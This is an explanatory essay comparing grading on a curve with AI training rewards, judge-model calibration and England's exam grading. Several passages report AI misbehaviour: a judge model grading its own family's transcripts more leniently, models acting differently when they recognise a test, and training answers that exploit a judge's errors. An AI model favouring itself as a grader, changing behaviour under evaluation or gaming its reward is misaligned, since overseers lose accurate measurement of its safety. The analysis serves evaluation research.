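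*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a simple fix, which is to discard groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong and sample more prompts until the batch is full. The researchers tested this along with several other changes on the 2024 AIME, a difficult US mathematics competition for high school students. Ordinary GRPO brought their model to 30%, the other changes raised that to 42%, and discarding the uniform groups raised it to 50%. They added the changes one at a time, so discarding the uniform groups might have added more or less than 8 points in a different order.

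The repair uses a lot of computing power. In one run, *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports, the system discarded 60.7% of the groups it generated. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, since a few very long answers take up most of the time anyway, and reports that its model reached the same performance sooner with the filter. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter also removes most of the hardest prompts, which may be the ones the model most needs to practice, and gives those prompts more attempts instead. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 attempts capture 95% of the signal from a prompt the model gets right half the time, while a prompt it gets right 5% of the time needs 69.

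Another fix is to stop grading on a curve. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compares Dr. GRPO, which grades on a curve, with a fixed rule that gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. With four answers per prompt, models trained with the fixed rule scored 73.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28.4% for Dr. GRPO. With eight, the scores were 85.8% and 81.7%. Grading on a curve lowered scores mainly in small groups, where all the answers often get the same mark.

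The fixed rule works well for mathematics because a program can check the answers, and the program's standard doesn't drift. If a judge model became lenient and passed most wrong answers, the rule would reinforce them. Under GRPO, a group in which every answer passed would have no effect on training, so it would waste computing power but wouldn't teach the model the wrong answers.

### Rewards from win rates

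GRPO still depends on how far apart the scores are. A method can remove this dependence by counting only which answers beat which. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pref-GRPO* for a model that generates images from text. When they used ordinary reward models, scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. They attribute this to an "illusory advantage", in which similar images get nearly identical scores and GRPO's division by the spread of scores turns trivial differences into strong training signals.

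In their method, the model generates eight images for each description, and a judge picks the better image in every pair. The reward of an image is its win rate

w_i = number of images it beats / (G − 1)

This is the same formula that Harvard will use to calculate percentile rank for honors. If the judge is consistent, the win rates of eight images are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and GRPO's normalization turns them into advantages that run from −1.53 to +1.53 in equal steps. Every group gets the same distribution, as in a course with a full curve.

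| Reward used in training | Follows the description (out of 100) | ImageReward quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 1.38 |
| Pairwise win rates | 69.5 | 1.44 |

Training on win rates did best on both measures, and the largest gain was in writing the requested text correctly inside images. The quality score is weaker evidence, because it also rose for the model trained on HPSv2 scores, even though that model's images were visibly oversaturated. The two methods also used different judges, UnifiedReward-Think for pairwise comparisons and UnifiedReward for single scores, so some of the improvement may come from a better judge.

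Win rates don't fully solve the problem of trivial differences. If eight images are equally good and the judge must pick a winner in each pair, some will win more often by chance. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives those chance differences as much weight as real ones. Win rates help when a judge compares two images more reliably than it scores either one alone, which Wang, Li and colleagues think is usually the case for similar images. They also require more judging, since eight images form 28 pairs.

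With only two answers per prompt, GRPO reduces to a pairwise comparison. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close they are. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that a bonus for giving two different answers cancels out, because both answers receive it. The same happens to any reward that all answers in the group share equally.

### Rewards from quantiles

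Like percentile ranks, win rates hide progress, because they always average one half. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, avoid this by comparing answers with a fixed group. Before training, a reference model, usually the starting version of the model, answers each prompt one or more times. The reward of a new answer y to prompt x is then the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher:

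R_q(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)), with y′ drawn from the reference model

If ties are rare, the scores of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 by construction. The trained model's average score can rise because most of its answers can beat the reference model's. A school could do something similar by giving each student in a later class a percentile within the class of 2015, if someone marked both classes' work by the same standard.

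Matrenok and colleagues chose this distribution for a mathematical reason. When training balances reward against a penalty β for moving away from the reference model, the ideal model gives each answer the probability

new probability = old probability × e^(R/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is normally too hard to calculate, because it depends on every possible answer. With evenly spread rewards, it is simply β(e^(1/β) − 1), so the training target for each answer is known exactly. If β is 0.1, an answer at the very top should become 10 times as likely as before, and one in the middle about 15 times less likely. These numbers are the same for every prompt, including prompts to which all of the reference model's answers are bad, so this method also reinforces the best of a bad group.

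The researchers trained 225 models with their method, QRPO, and 225 with each of three competing methods that learn from pairs of answers. On a chat benchmark that corrects for answer length, the best Llama model trained with QRPO scored 50.6% with one dataset and 49.8% with another, while the best competitor scored 49.2% and 47.0%. QRPO had almost no advantage with Mistral, another base model. In a programming task, solutions from the model trained with QRPO passed 32.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.2% for the best competitor and 20.9% before training.

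These results support giving each answer its own target, but they provide less evidence about quantiles. None of the competing methods used the raw scores as individual targets, and the best chat models compared each answer with only one or three reference answers. With one reference answer, the quantile records only whether the new answer did at least as well.

QRPO may work better partly because it keeps information that is lost when scores are turned into preferences. When a preference method compares two good answers, it still trains the model against one of them. The reward model in these experiments had learned not to favor long answers for their length. Methods that turned its scores into preferences produced models with a clear length bias, while QRPO and a method that used score differences did not.

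### When ratings beat rankings

Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that turning scores into rankings throws away useful information, even if every reviewer uses the scale arbitrarily. People often do this because they don't trust the scores. One reviewer's 7 may be another's 4, but both can say which of two papers they prefer.

The simplest case has two papers and two reviewers, with one paper assigned at random to each reviewer. Reviewer j gives a paper of true quality x the score f_j(x). Nobody knows the function f_j, and an adversary may even choose it, but it must be strictly increasing, so a better paper always gets a higher score from the same reviewer. Because neither reviewer sees both papers, there is no ranking of the two, and a method that relies on rankings can only guess which is better.

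Choosing the paper with the higher score may be no better than guessing. If one reviewer always scores above the other, that rule just picks whichever paper the generous reviewer received. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case. But a rule that involves some chance can. It picks the higher-scored paper with probability

(1 + w(|y₁ − y₂|)) / 2

where y₁ and y₂ are the scores and w is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to 1, such as w(d) = d / (1 + d).

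Suppose the papers have true qualities of 3 and 2. One reviewer reports the true quality, and the other adds 5.

| Generous reviewer gets | Scores of the better and worse paper | Gap | Chance of picking the better paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better paper | 8 and 2 | 6 | 92.9% |
| The worse paper | 3 and 7 | 4 | 10.0% |

Each assignment is equally likely, so the rule is right 51.4% of the time. It does better than chance because the gap between the scores is wider when the generous reviewer has the better paper. The same reasoning works for any strictly increasing functions, because the worse paper can get the higher score in at most one of the two assignments, and the gap is always smaller in that assignment.

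Wang and Shah extend the result to larger problems. When many reviewers each rate one of two items, comparing the items' average or median scores can still do no better than guessing, but applying their rule to pairs of reviewers and taking a majority vote always does better than guessing. When reviewers each rate two items from a longer list, a method that uses the ratings recovers the full correct order more often than any method that uses only rankings, if every true order is equally likely beforehand.

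The guarantee reduces accuracy when reviewers are well calibrated. If both reviewers in the example reported the true quality, trusting the higher score would always be right, but Wang and Shah's rule would be right only 75% of the time. In their simulation, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when both reviewers were accurate, and 9% fewer when one was generous.

One judge normally scores all the answers in a GRPO group, so its scores already give a complete ranking, and the theorem doesn't mean that GRPO should use scores instead of win rates. Wang and Shah's argument matters more when different people or models score different answers. Even then, the theorem assumes that each judge's scores strictly increase with the quality of the answer, and some judges' scores don't. A judge fails this condition if it gives most answers the same score or prefers a long bad answer to a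 short good one. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where people's ratings may not agree with their own rankings.

### Which kinds of drift a curve removes

| Change in the judge | GRPO | Win rates | Quantiles against a fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores rise equally | Removed | Removed | Removed if the judge also rescores the old answers |
| Scores stretch or shrink unevenly but keep their order | Partly removed | Removed | Removed if the judge also rescores the old answers |
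| Answers change places | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| All answers get the same score | No signal | No signal | No distinction between answers |

An uneven change in a judge's scoring can alter GRPO's advantages even if the answers keep the same ranking. Suppose a judge scores three answers 4, 6 and 9. The average is 6.3, so training discourages the answer that scored 6. If the judge becomes stricter about excellent work and scores the answers 4, 6 and 7, the average falls to 5.7 and training reinforces the same answer.

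Grading on a curve cancels a uniform change in scores only if the new scores still fit on the scale. Suppose a judge scores four answers 7, 8, 9 and 10 out of 10, then becomes two points more generous. The scores become 9, 10, 10 and 10, and the advantage of the answer that used to get an 8 rises from −0.45 to +0.58. The same version of the judge must also score the whole group. If one version scores half the answers and a more generous version scores the rest, the difference in severity looks like a difference in quality.

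None of these curves removes the effect of a change in the judge's preferences. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, stresses that GRPO depends on the reward model ranking the answers in a group correctly, since a reversed ranking pushes the model in the wrong direction. Random errors can also reverse an advantage, as *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) explains for judges that score the same answer differently when its presentation changes. If a judge's random errors are as large as the real differences among eight answers, an answer one standard deviation better than average will still get a negative advantage about 14% of the time. If the errors are twice as large, this will happen about 30% of the time.

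Grading on a curve also doesn't stop overoptimization, because the answers that best exploit the judge's errors still rank highest in each group. The advantages average zero throughout training, so developers can't use them to detect this. They need to keep the raw scores as well if they want to notice drift.

### Answers to one prompt and students in one course

Grading on a curve suits a group of answers better than a class of students. The answers all come from the same model at the same moment and respond to the same prompt, so a difficult prompt doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. Students bring different preparation to a course and often choose it themselves. They also compete on grades with students from other courses, so a fixed share of As is unfair to students in a strong class. GRPO never ranks answers to different prompts against each other. It can discourage a good answer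 that happened to appear among better ones, but this doesn't hurt anyone's prospects as a low grade can, and the model still moves toward the better answers.

Training can also replace an uninformative group. The system in *DAPO* discards a group of answers with equal rewards and tries another prompt, while a college can't replace a class because every student did equally well. Developers can also sample more answers when the comparison is too noisy, but each extra answer takes computing power, and most groups are smaller than a lecture course.

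Small groups can make a correct answer to a hard problem look less exceptional than it is. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and makes eight attempts. A group with no correct answers gives no training signal, so only groups with at least one count, and their average success rate is about 15%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyzes this bias and shows that dividing by the standard deviation changes its size but doesn't remove it.

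The comparison group also improves along with the model. An answer that was above average in the first week of training may be below average in the last, which keeps pressure on the model to improve, as a rising standard for honors would for college students. But if the judge can no longer distinguish good answers from better ones, GRPO still rewards some answers and penalizes others based on whatever differences remain in the scores, whereas an instructor could decline to rank equally excellent students.

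## Fixed quotas and safety thresholds

A ranking is enough to guide training, because the model only has to produce more answers like its better ones. But someone deciding whether to release a model, or whether to show a user a particular answer, has to know whether that model or answer is acceptable. They can't tell this from a ranking of eight answers, because all eight could be dangerous or all eight harmless.

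### What a 5% quota misses

Suppose a judge model ranks outputs from most to least harmful without error. A developer has it rank 1,000 outputs from each of two models and flags the top 5% from each. Model A's 1,000 outputs include 20 harmful ones, and model B's include 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Outputs flagged | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 30 | 0 |
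| Harmful outputs missed | 0 | 50 |

If the developer replaced A with B, the number of flags would stay at 50, but the number of harmful outputs would rise fivefold. Improving the ranking could not prevent this, because the ranking is already perfect.

Reading the flagged outputs would reveal part of the change. Reviewers would find 20 harmful outputs from A and 50 from B, but they would still find only 50 if B had produced 500. A random sample doesn't cap the count this way. In 200 outputs drawn at random from each model, reviewers would find about four harmful ones from A and 20 from B. However, random samples often miss rare harms. If reviewers find nothing harmful in 200 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

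If a fixed threshold on the judge's harm score were set exactly where harm begins, it would flag 20 outputs from A and 100 from B. But if a new version of the judge scored everything as slightly more harmful, the flags for A might also rise to 100, even though A had not changed. A rise in flags under a fixed threshold could therefore come from a change in the model or in the judge, whereas a quota would hide the change in the model altogether.

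### Why a review team may still want a quota

If human reviewers can read 50 outputs a day, a fixed threshold may flag 100, so that someone has to decide which half to skip, or only five, which leaves most of the day unused. A quota always gives them the 50 outputs the judge ranks as most likely to be harmful. If the ranking is good, no other set of 50 would contain more harmful outputs. As with grading on a curve, a uniform change in the judge's severity doesn't affect which outputs are selected.

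The number of harmful outputs the team finds depends on how it divides the quota. With time for 100 reviews, it could read the top 50 outputs from each model and find 70 of the 120 harmful ones. If it instead read the top 100 from a combined list of all 2,000 outputs, it would find 100 harmful ones.

The combined list works only if the judge applies the same standard to both models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. It reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. A judge with that bias would place Claude's outputs lower on a combined list, so fewer of them would be read.

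Used this way, the quota determines what people read, and people still decide what is harmful.

### Comparable outcomes in England

England's school exams are the closest historical test of holding a grade distribution steady on a large scale. Students take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18. Several exam boards set the papers, and the regulator, Ofqual, oversees the grades. GCSE grades run from 1 up to 9, with 4 as the standard pass.

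Some years' papers are harder than others, so the boards set the grade boundaries after marking. Under a policy called comparable outcomes, they aim to give similar grades to students with similar earlier results, whatever the year. HEPI's *Understanding A level and GCSE results*, from a higher education think tank, explains that the boards use tests taken at the end of primary school to predict GCSE grades, and GCSE results to predict A-level grades. Pearson's *Understanding marks and grades* describes the prediction matrix that each subject uses. In simplified form,

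predicted share with a grade = Σ (share of this year's students in group g) × (share of earlier students in group g who got the grade)

where each group g contains students with similar earlier results. For example:

| Earlier results | Past students with a grade 7 or above | Share of last year's students | Share of this year's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Middle | 15% | 40% | 40% |
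| Low | 2% | 30% | 20% |
| Predicted share with a 7 or above | | 21.6% | 26.4% |

If 26.4% of this year's students score at least 61 marks, the boundary for a 7 is set at about 61. A plain curve would have held the share of students getting a 7 or above at 21.6% and penalized students for belonging to a stronger year group. In Ofqual's *Some thoughts on comparable outcomes* (2016), Cath Jadhav, then its associate director for standards, stresses that the system allows for such changes in the mix of students.

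The prediction is also not binding. Senior examiners look at the work near each boundary, and Ofqual's *Reviewing GCSE, AS, A level and Level 3 Project outcome data* (2026) tells them to consider whether it matches the quality of summer 2025 work. A board can depart from its prediction if it has good evidence, and this is how real improvement can affect grades, according to Ofqual's explanation in Schools Week.

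But the formula can't account for changes since the earlier tests. If secondary schools taught mathematics better, students would score higher, the boundaries would rise and the grades would stay the same. If students did worse, the boundaries would fall and the grades would still not change. HEPI describes how the boards broadly tied standards to 2019 after the pandemic, so that students wouldn't get lower grades for having learned less. This was deliberately lenient, but it meant the grades couldn't be used to measure how much learning the country had lost.

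### A separate test for real change

In 2017 England introduced the National Reference Test to measure changes that comparable outcomes can't. A sample of students takes a one-hour test in mathematics or English a few months before their GCSEs. The questions stay the same from year to year, and no student sees more than two of the eight blocks, which helps keep the questions secret. Paul Newton, Ofqual's research chair, calls the test "an antidote to our use of comparable outcomes" in Tes' *GCSEs*, because the default assumption under that policy is that nothing has changed.

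More than 13,500 students at 350 schools took part in 2026. Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) converts their performance into the share who would be expected to reach each grade:

| | 2017 | 2026 | Effect on 2026 grade boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 7 or above | 19.9% | 23.9% | Lower for grades 5 to 9 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 or above | 70.7% | 71.6% | None |
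| English, grade 7 or above | 16.8% | 17.6% | None |
| English, grade 4 or above | 69.9% | 66.1% | None |

The margins of error are 1.2 to 1.6 points either way, and only the rise at grade 7 in mathematics and the fall at grade 4 in English were statistically significant. Ofqual told the boards to allow for the rise in mathematics. Whittaker (2026), in *GCSE results day 2026*, reports that the share of mathematics GCSEs at grade 7 or above went from 21.5% to 22.3%, and that this was the first time the reference test had directly affected grades.

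Ofqual took nine years to make an adjustment partly because it is cautious. Mathematics scores were also significantly above the 2017 level in 2019, 2024 and 2025, but Ofqual made no adjustment in those years. In 2019 it suspected a "sawtooth effect", in which results dip when a new exam begins and recover as schools get used to it. In 2024 and 2025 it wanted more evidence of a lasting trend. Tes reports that Ofqual would have made an adjustment in 2020 if not for the pandemic.

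Ofqual did not act on the fall in English because it saw no clear and sustained trend. That summer the reference test result was 3.8 points below its 2017 level, but the share of English GCSEs at grade 4 or above rose slightly, from 70.6% to 71.4%, so if the fall is real, the grades do not reflect it.

Students have little reason to try hard on a test that doesn't count. In 2026 they reported less effort than students had in 2017, and Ofqual estimates that this explains part, but not most, of the fall in English. It does not explain the rise in mathematics. Tests of AI models have a related weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

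It is reasonable to assume no change in a whole country's 16-year-olds. The large rise in mathematics was four percentage points in nine years, and Ofqual could wait for several more results before acting. But a model's rate of harmful outputs can change fivefold with one update, and people may suffer while a developer waits for a trend. A safety team that borrowed England's method would need to give its reference test much more weight than Ofqual gives its own.

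### The 2020 algorithm

In March 2020 the government canceled that summer's exams because of the pandemic and asked for grades with a distribution similar to that of other years. Ofqual asked schools for each student's most likely grade and for a ranking of the students in each subject. It wanted the ranking because research had found that people judge better by comparison than in absolute terms.

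The teachers' grades were much higher than past results. In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual calculates that under these grades the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would perform on a good day. Each prediction may have been reasonable, but in any exam some students have a bad day.

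Ofqual's algorithm used each school's past results and its students' earlier attainment to predict the distribution of grades in each subject. It then assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. Where a school had entered fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past years, the algorithm gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no statistical model could make reliable predictions for such small groups.

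Ofqual published the A-level results on August 13. The algorithm had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.2%. About 70% of students had at least one grade changed, nearly always downward. After public protest, the government announced on August 17 that students would receive the teacher's grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher. The share of grades at A or above ended up 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, compared with 2.4 points higher under the algorithm alone.

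The algorithm adjusted for the fact that some schools had been much more optimistic than others. Without an adjustment, a student's grade would have depended on how generous the school was. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) also compared GCSE grades with the results of students who had taken the National Reference Test that spring. In English, the test and the 2019 exams agreed for 84.1% of students on whether they had reached grade 7. The figure was 83.8% for the algorithm's grades in 2020 and 81.3% for the final grades. In mathematics, agreement was between 88% and 90% in all three cases. By this measure, the algorithm did about as well as real exams, but the check covers only two GCSE subjects, and the algorithm's A level grades were already controversial.

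The objection was about individual students. If the algorithm predicted no A* grades for a school, even its best student couldn't get one. When Ofqual tested the method on 2019 data, the predicted grade was within one grade of the actual result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That is respectable for a statistical model, but a single grade can decide whether someone gets a university place. Students also had no exam script to point to, because the prediction rested on other people's performance.

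Many people believed that the algorithm favored privileged students. The following figures for three types of school help explain why.

| | A or above, 2019 | Algorithm, 2020 | Final grades, 2020 | Share of 2020 entries exempt as small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-charging) schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% | 8.3% |
| Academies (state-funded schools) | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% | 4.4% |
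| Sixth form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 0.6% |

Ofqual attributes the uneven gains under the algorithm mainly to small classes, which are more common in independent schools and kept their teachers' generous grades. Exempting small classes was statistically sensible but gave independent schools an advantage, which remained after the algorithm was withdrawn. In the final grades, the share at A or above rose by 17 percentage points in independent schools and by 10 in sixth form colleges, partly because independent schools had more students close to an A.

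*Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, by the Office for Statistics Regulation, reviewed the grading models used in the four UK nations, all of which later withdrew the models' grades. It concluded that the regulators checked results carefully for large groups but did little human review of individual cases before results day, although they could have foreseen complaints about students whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions. It also found that the regulators had not fully communicated how uncertain the models' predictions were.

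The comparable outcomes policy has lasted much longer. One important difference is that students sit a common exam in a normal year. The policy moves the grade boundaries for everyone, but each student's own marks determine which side of a boundary they fall on. In 2020 there was no common exam, so the predicted distribution for each school played a large part in deciding individual grades. A separate 5% quota for each AI model resembles the 2020 method, while a combined list scored by one judge is closer to a normal year.

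### Leaderboard ratings

Public leaderboards often rank AI models by having people choose between two models' answers, then fitting a form of the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. On the scale that many of them use, a model that leads another by d points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. As with reward models, the votes can't determine where zero lies, so the leaderboard has to fix it by convention.

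Suppose a leaderboard keeps the average rating at 1,000, and three models have ratings of 900, 1,000 and 1,100. The weakest model drops out, and a new one enters that is 100 points stronger than the best. The ratings become 900, 1,000 and 1,100 again, but the model that used to have 1,000 now has 900, even though its answers haven't changed. The leaderboard can avoid this by fixing one model's rating instead of the average. Even then, a rating can't show whether the top model is safe. If every model became equally more willing to help with a crime, voters would still choose between similar answers, and the ratings might not move.

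### Judge scores in system cards

In Anthropic's audit for the Mythos 5.1 system card, an investigator model tests the new model in about 2,100 scenarios, such as attempts at misuse, and a judge model scores each transcript on several dozen kinds of behavior. The judge scores nearly every behavior in every transcript, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic warns that the scores are "often difficult to interpret in absolute terms" and are useful mainly for comparing models.

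If 1% of transcripts get a 10 for some dangerous behavior and the rest get a 1, the average is 1.09. A model could behave dangerously at every opportunity and still get this reassuringly low average. Doubling the number of scenarios that offer the opportunity would raise the average to 1.18 without any change in the model.

Anthropic's main conclusions from the audit are therefore relative, and they don't establish how much misbehavior would have been too much for release. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as its "most aligned model to date" on this audit. By September, it was describing Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, which also served as the judge. Anthropic released both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so a model evidently didn't have to be the best so far to be released.

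Scores from different system cards are harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that readers should generally not compare its results directly with those in earlier cards, because OpenAI's policies, graders and test data change over time. For a fairer comparison, OpenAI reports results for some earlier models alongside Astra's. Anthropic similarly uses one judge for all its models when it compares their rates of cheating during training. But it cautions that the models trained on different mixes of tasks, which could account for some of the differences.

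Even a comparison with the same judge and questions can favor the newer model. OpenAI built its main safety test around conversations in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally. It took its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) from attacks on earlier models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models' low scores on its jailbreak test are expected because of how the prompts were chosen. It also warns that error rates on its main safety test don't represent ordinary use, so they don't measure how often the model causes harm.

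### Thresholds that move

Developers set some absolute standards. OpenAI rates a model's cybersecurity ability as "Critical" if the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It concluded that Astra meets this standard and strengthened its safeguards. If every competitor's model could do the same, Astra would no longer stand out in a ranking but would be just as dangerous.

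A judge can also apply an absolute standard if each score has a stated meaning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses such a measure for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model's internal activity shows that it believes it is being tested, and a score of 6 or more means that this belief affected something the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or above, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. This percentage is easier to interpret than an average, but it still depends on the judge's calibration. cheema objects that it doesn't show how much the model's behavior changed, or whether the behavior became better or worse.

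People can dispute what a result near a threshold means. With its safety training removed, Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed so easy that it could not separate strong models. Those are good reasons to doubt the test, but a threshold offers less protection if the developer can set aside the result after seeing it. A small change in strictness near a threshold can reverse the decision, as leniency at the pass mark can in schools.

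A developer can also rewrite the standard. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) examines a threshold that Anthropic uses for chemical and biological weapons. The earlier wording covered a model that could help people obtain and deploy such weapons. The new wording requires a model that can replace human experts of whom only a few exist in the world. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the paper argues that it makes the threshold harder to meet, so a model that falls short of the new standard might have met the old one. Assessing Opus 4.8 against both wordings would have distinguished a change in the model from a change in the standard.

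## Keeping a scale fixed with anchor items

The main alternative to fixing the share of each score with a quota is to fix what each score means. A 7 this year then stands for the same quality as a 7 last year, however many items earn one. This requires something that does not change between the two years, so England's National Reference Test repeats its questions, and an AI developer can have each new judge re-score the same anchor set.

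Anchor items work better with AI judges than with people. A teacher who marks the same essay every month will remember it and may repeat the old mark. A judge model normally has no memory of earlier calls, so it can re-score the same items hundreds of times.

### Equating through common items

Equating converts scores from one rater, test or version to the scale of another. Suppose an old and a new judge each give the same 100 anchor essays a score out of 1000. The old judge's scores have a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 150, while the new judge's have a mean of 470 and a standard deviation of 100. A developer wants to know what a 570 from the new judge would have been on the old judge's scale.

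The simplest conversion adds the difference between the averages, 130 points, and gives 700. Linear equating also adjusts for the spread:

converted score = old average + (old SD / new SD) × (new score − new average)

This gives 600 + 1.5 × 100, or 750. Equipercentile equating matches scores by rank instead. If 570 is higher than 80% of the anchor essays' scores under the new judge, it converts to the score that was higher than 80% of them under the old judge. This method can correct for a judge that has become stricter on strong work and softer on weak work, but it needs more anchors because only a few of them determine each part of the conversion.

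Equipercentile equating resembles grading on a curve, but it fixes the score distribution only for the anchors. If this year's essays are better than the anchors, more of them get high converted scores, which a fixed quota of high scores would not allow.

### The many-facet Rasch model

When many raters each score different items, developers need to estimate all the raters' severities together. Testing organizations often use the many-facet Rasch model, which builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Its formula is close to the ones that Uto and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used for human raters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

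ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

where θ is again the quality of the item, δ the difficulty of the criterion, α the rater's severity and τ the difficulty of the step up to a score of k. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes each rater in the model as an independent expert, not a "scoring machine". Raters don't have to be equally strict, but each has to be consistent.

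With one criterion and pass/fail marks, the formula becomes ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − α. Suppose two raters mark the same anchor essays, then each marks a different batch of new essays. For simplicity, all the essays in a batch are equally good, and rater 1's severity is zero.

| | Rater 1 passes | Rater 2 passes | Estimated quality θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor essays | 73% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Batch X | 73% | – | 1.0 |
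| Batch Y | – | 62% | 1.5 |

On the anchors, the log-odds of a pass are 1 for rater 1 and 0 for rater 2, so rater 2's severity relative to rater 1 is 1. Rater 1 would have passed about 82% of batch Y, so Y is the better batch even though its pass rate is lower than batch X's. Without the anchors, nobody could tell whether rater 2 was strict or batch Y was weak.

Researchers also have to choose where zero lies on the scale. Sunkavalli sets the severity of the human scores to zero. Another common choice is to set the raters' average severity to zero, which works for comparing raters but would hide any drift they all shared.

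Correcting for rater severity doesn't change comparisons when every rater scores everything. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions by teams, four raters scored all 148 submissions. The harshest gave an average of 3.05 and the most generous 5.36, but the correction left the comparison between teams unchanged because every team had the same four raters.

### When one severity value is not enough

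Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether a single severity value can describe an AI rater. They used social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. They kept the comment and question values from the human ratings fixed, then estimated where nine language models stood on that scale. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median person.

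They then added a term to the formula for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The models were especially likely to label a comment as hate speech, but mostly less likely to label it as dehumanizing or as a call for violence or genocide. Correcting for each model's overall severity would therefore leave errors in opposite directions on different questions.

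Question order also mattered. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, most models became stricter, and for one model the odds of choosing an answer one step more hateful fell by almost half. A developer should therefore score anchors with exactly the same prompt as new work.

Raters can also make errors that have little to do with severity. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) explains how to find raters who stay near the middle of the scale, score at random, or let a general impression influence every mark. The estimates of quality may also be too imprecise to use. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model separately to human and AI ratings of summaries, and checks whether the differences between summaries are large enough relative to measurement error.

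### The AI Security Institute's model for autograders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has developed a related method for judge models, which it calls autograders. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, give each answer a hidden score

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

where "grader" is +1 for the autograder and −1 for a person, and "model" is +1 if model A wrote the answer and −1 if model B did. A set of estimated cutpoints divides φ into marks from 1 to 10. A single analysis gives both the difference between the graders, 2β₁, and the difference between the models, 2β₂. A team can therefore check its judge with the same data it uses to compare the models.

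Additional terms can detect favoritism. Suppose a person and two judges give these average marks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 7 | 6 |
| Judge 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Judge 2 | 7 | 5 |

Judge 1 scores both models one point lower than the person does, so the difference between its two scores matches the person's. Judge 2 is stricter only toward model B, and adding the same constant to all its scores can't correct that. If judge 2 comes from the same family as model A, it may be biased toward that family. Dubois and colleagues test for this by adding a separate term for each pairing of grader and model.

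Other terms measure whether a grader prefers longer answers. Longer answers may be better, so the useful figure is how much more the judge favors length than a careful person does. With several people and several judges, the method estimates an average for each group and how far each grader differs from it. The estimate for a grader with few scores then also draws on data from the rest of its group.

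The method can also show why graders disagree. In one example, a standard measure of agreement was below zero, which suggests serious disagreement. Agreement was much higher after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average severity, so most of the disagreement came from constant differences in severity. The real ratings in *Too Late to Prune* show a similar pattern. Agreement was close to zero because the raters differed so much in severity, but their scores for teams had correlations of 0.35 to 0.55.

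All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect, not how large these biases are in practice. None of them tracks a judge's scores over time, but a developer could do this by treating each version of the judge as a separate grader.

### What 100 human-scored essays repaired

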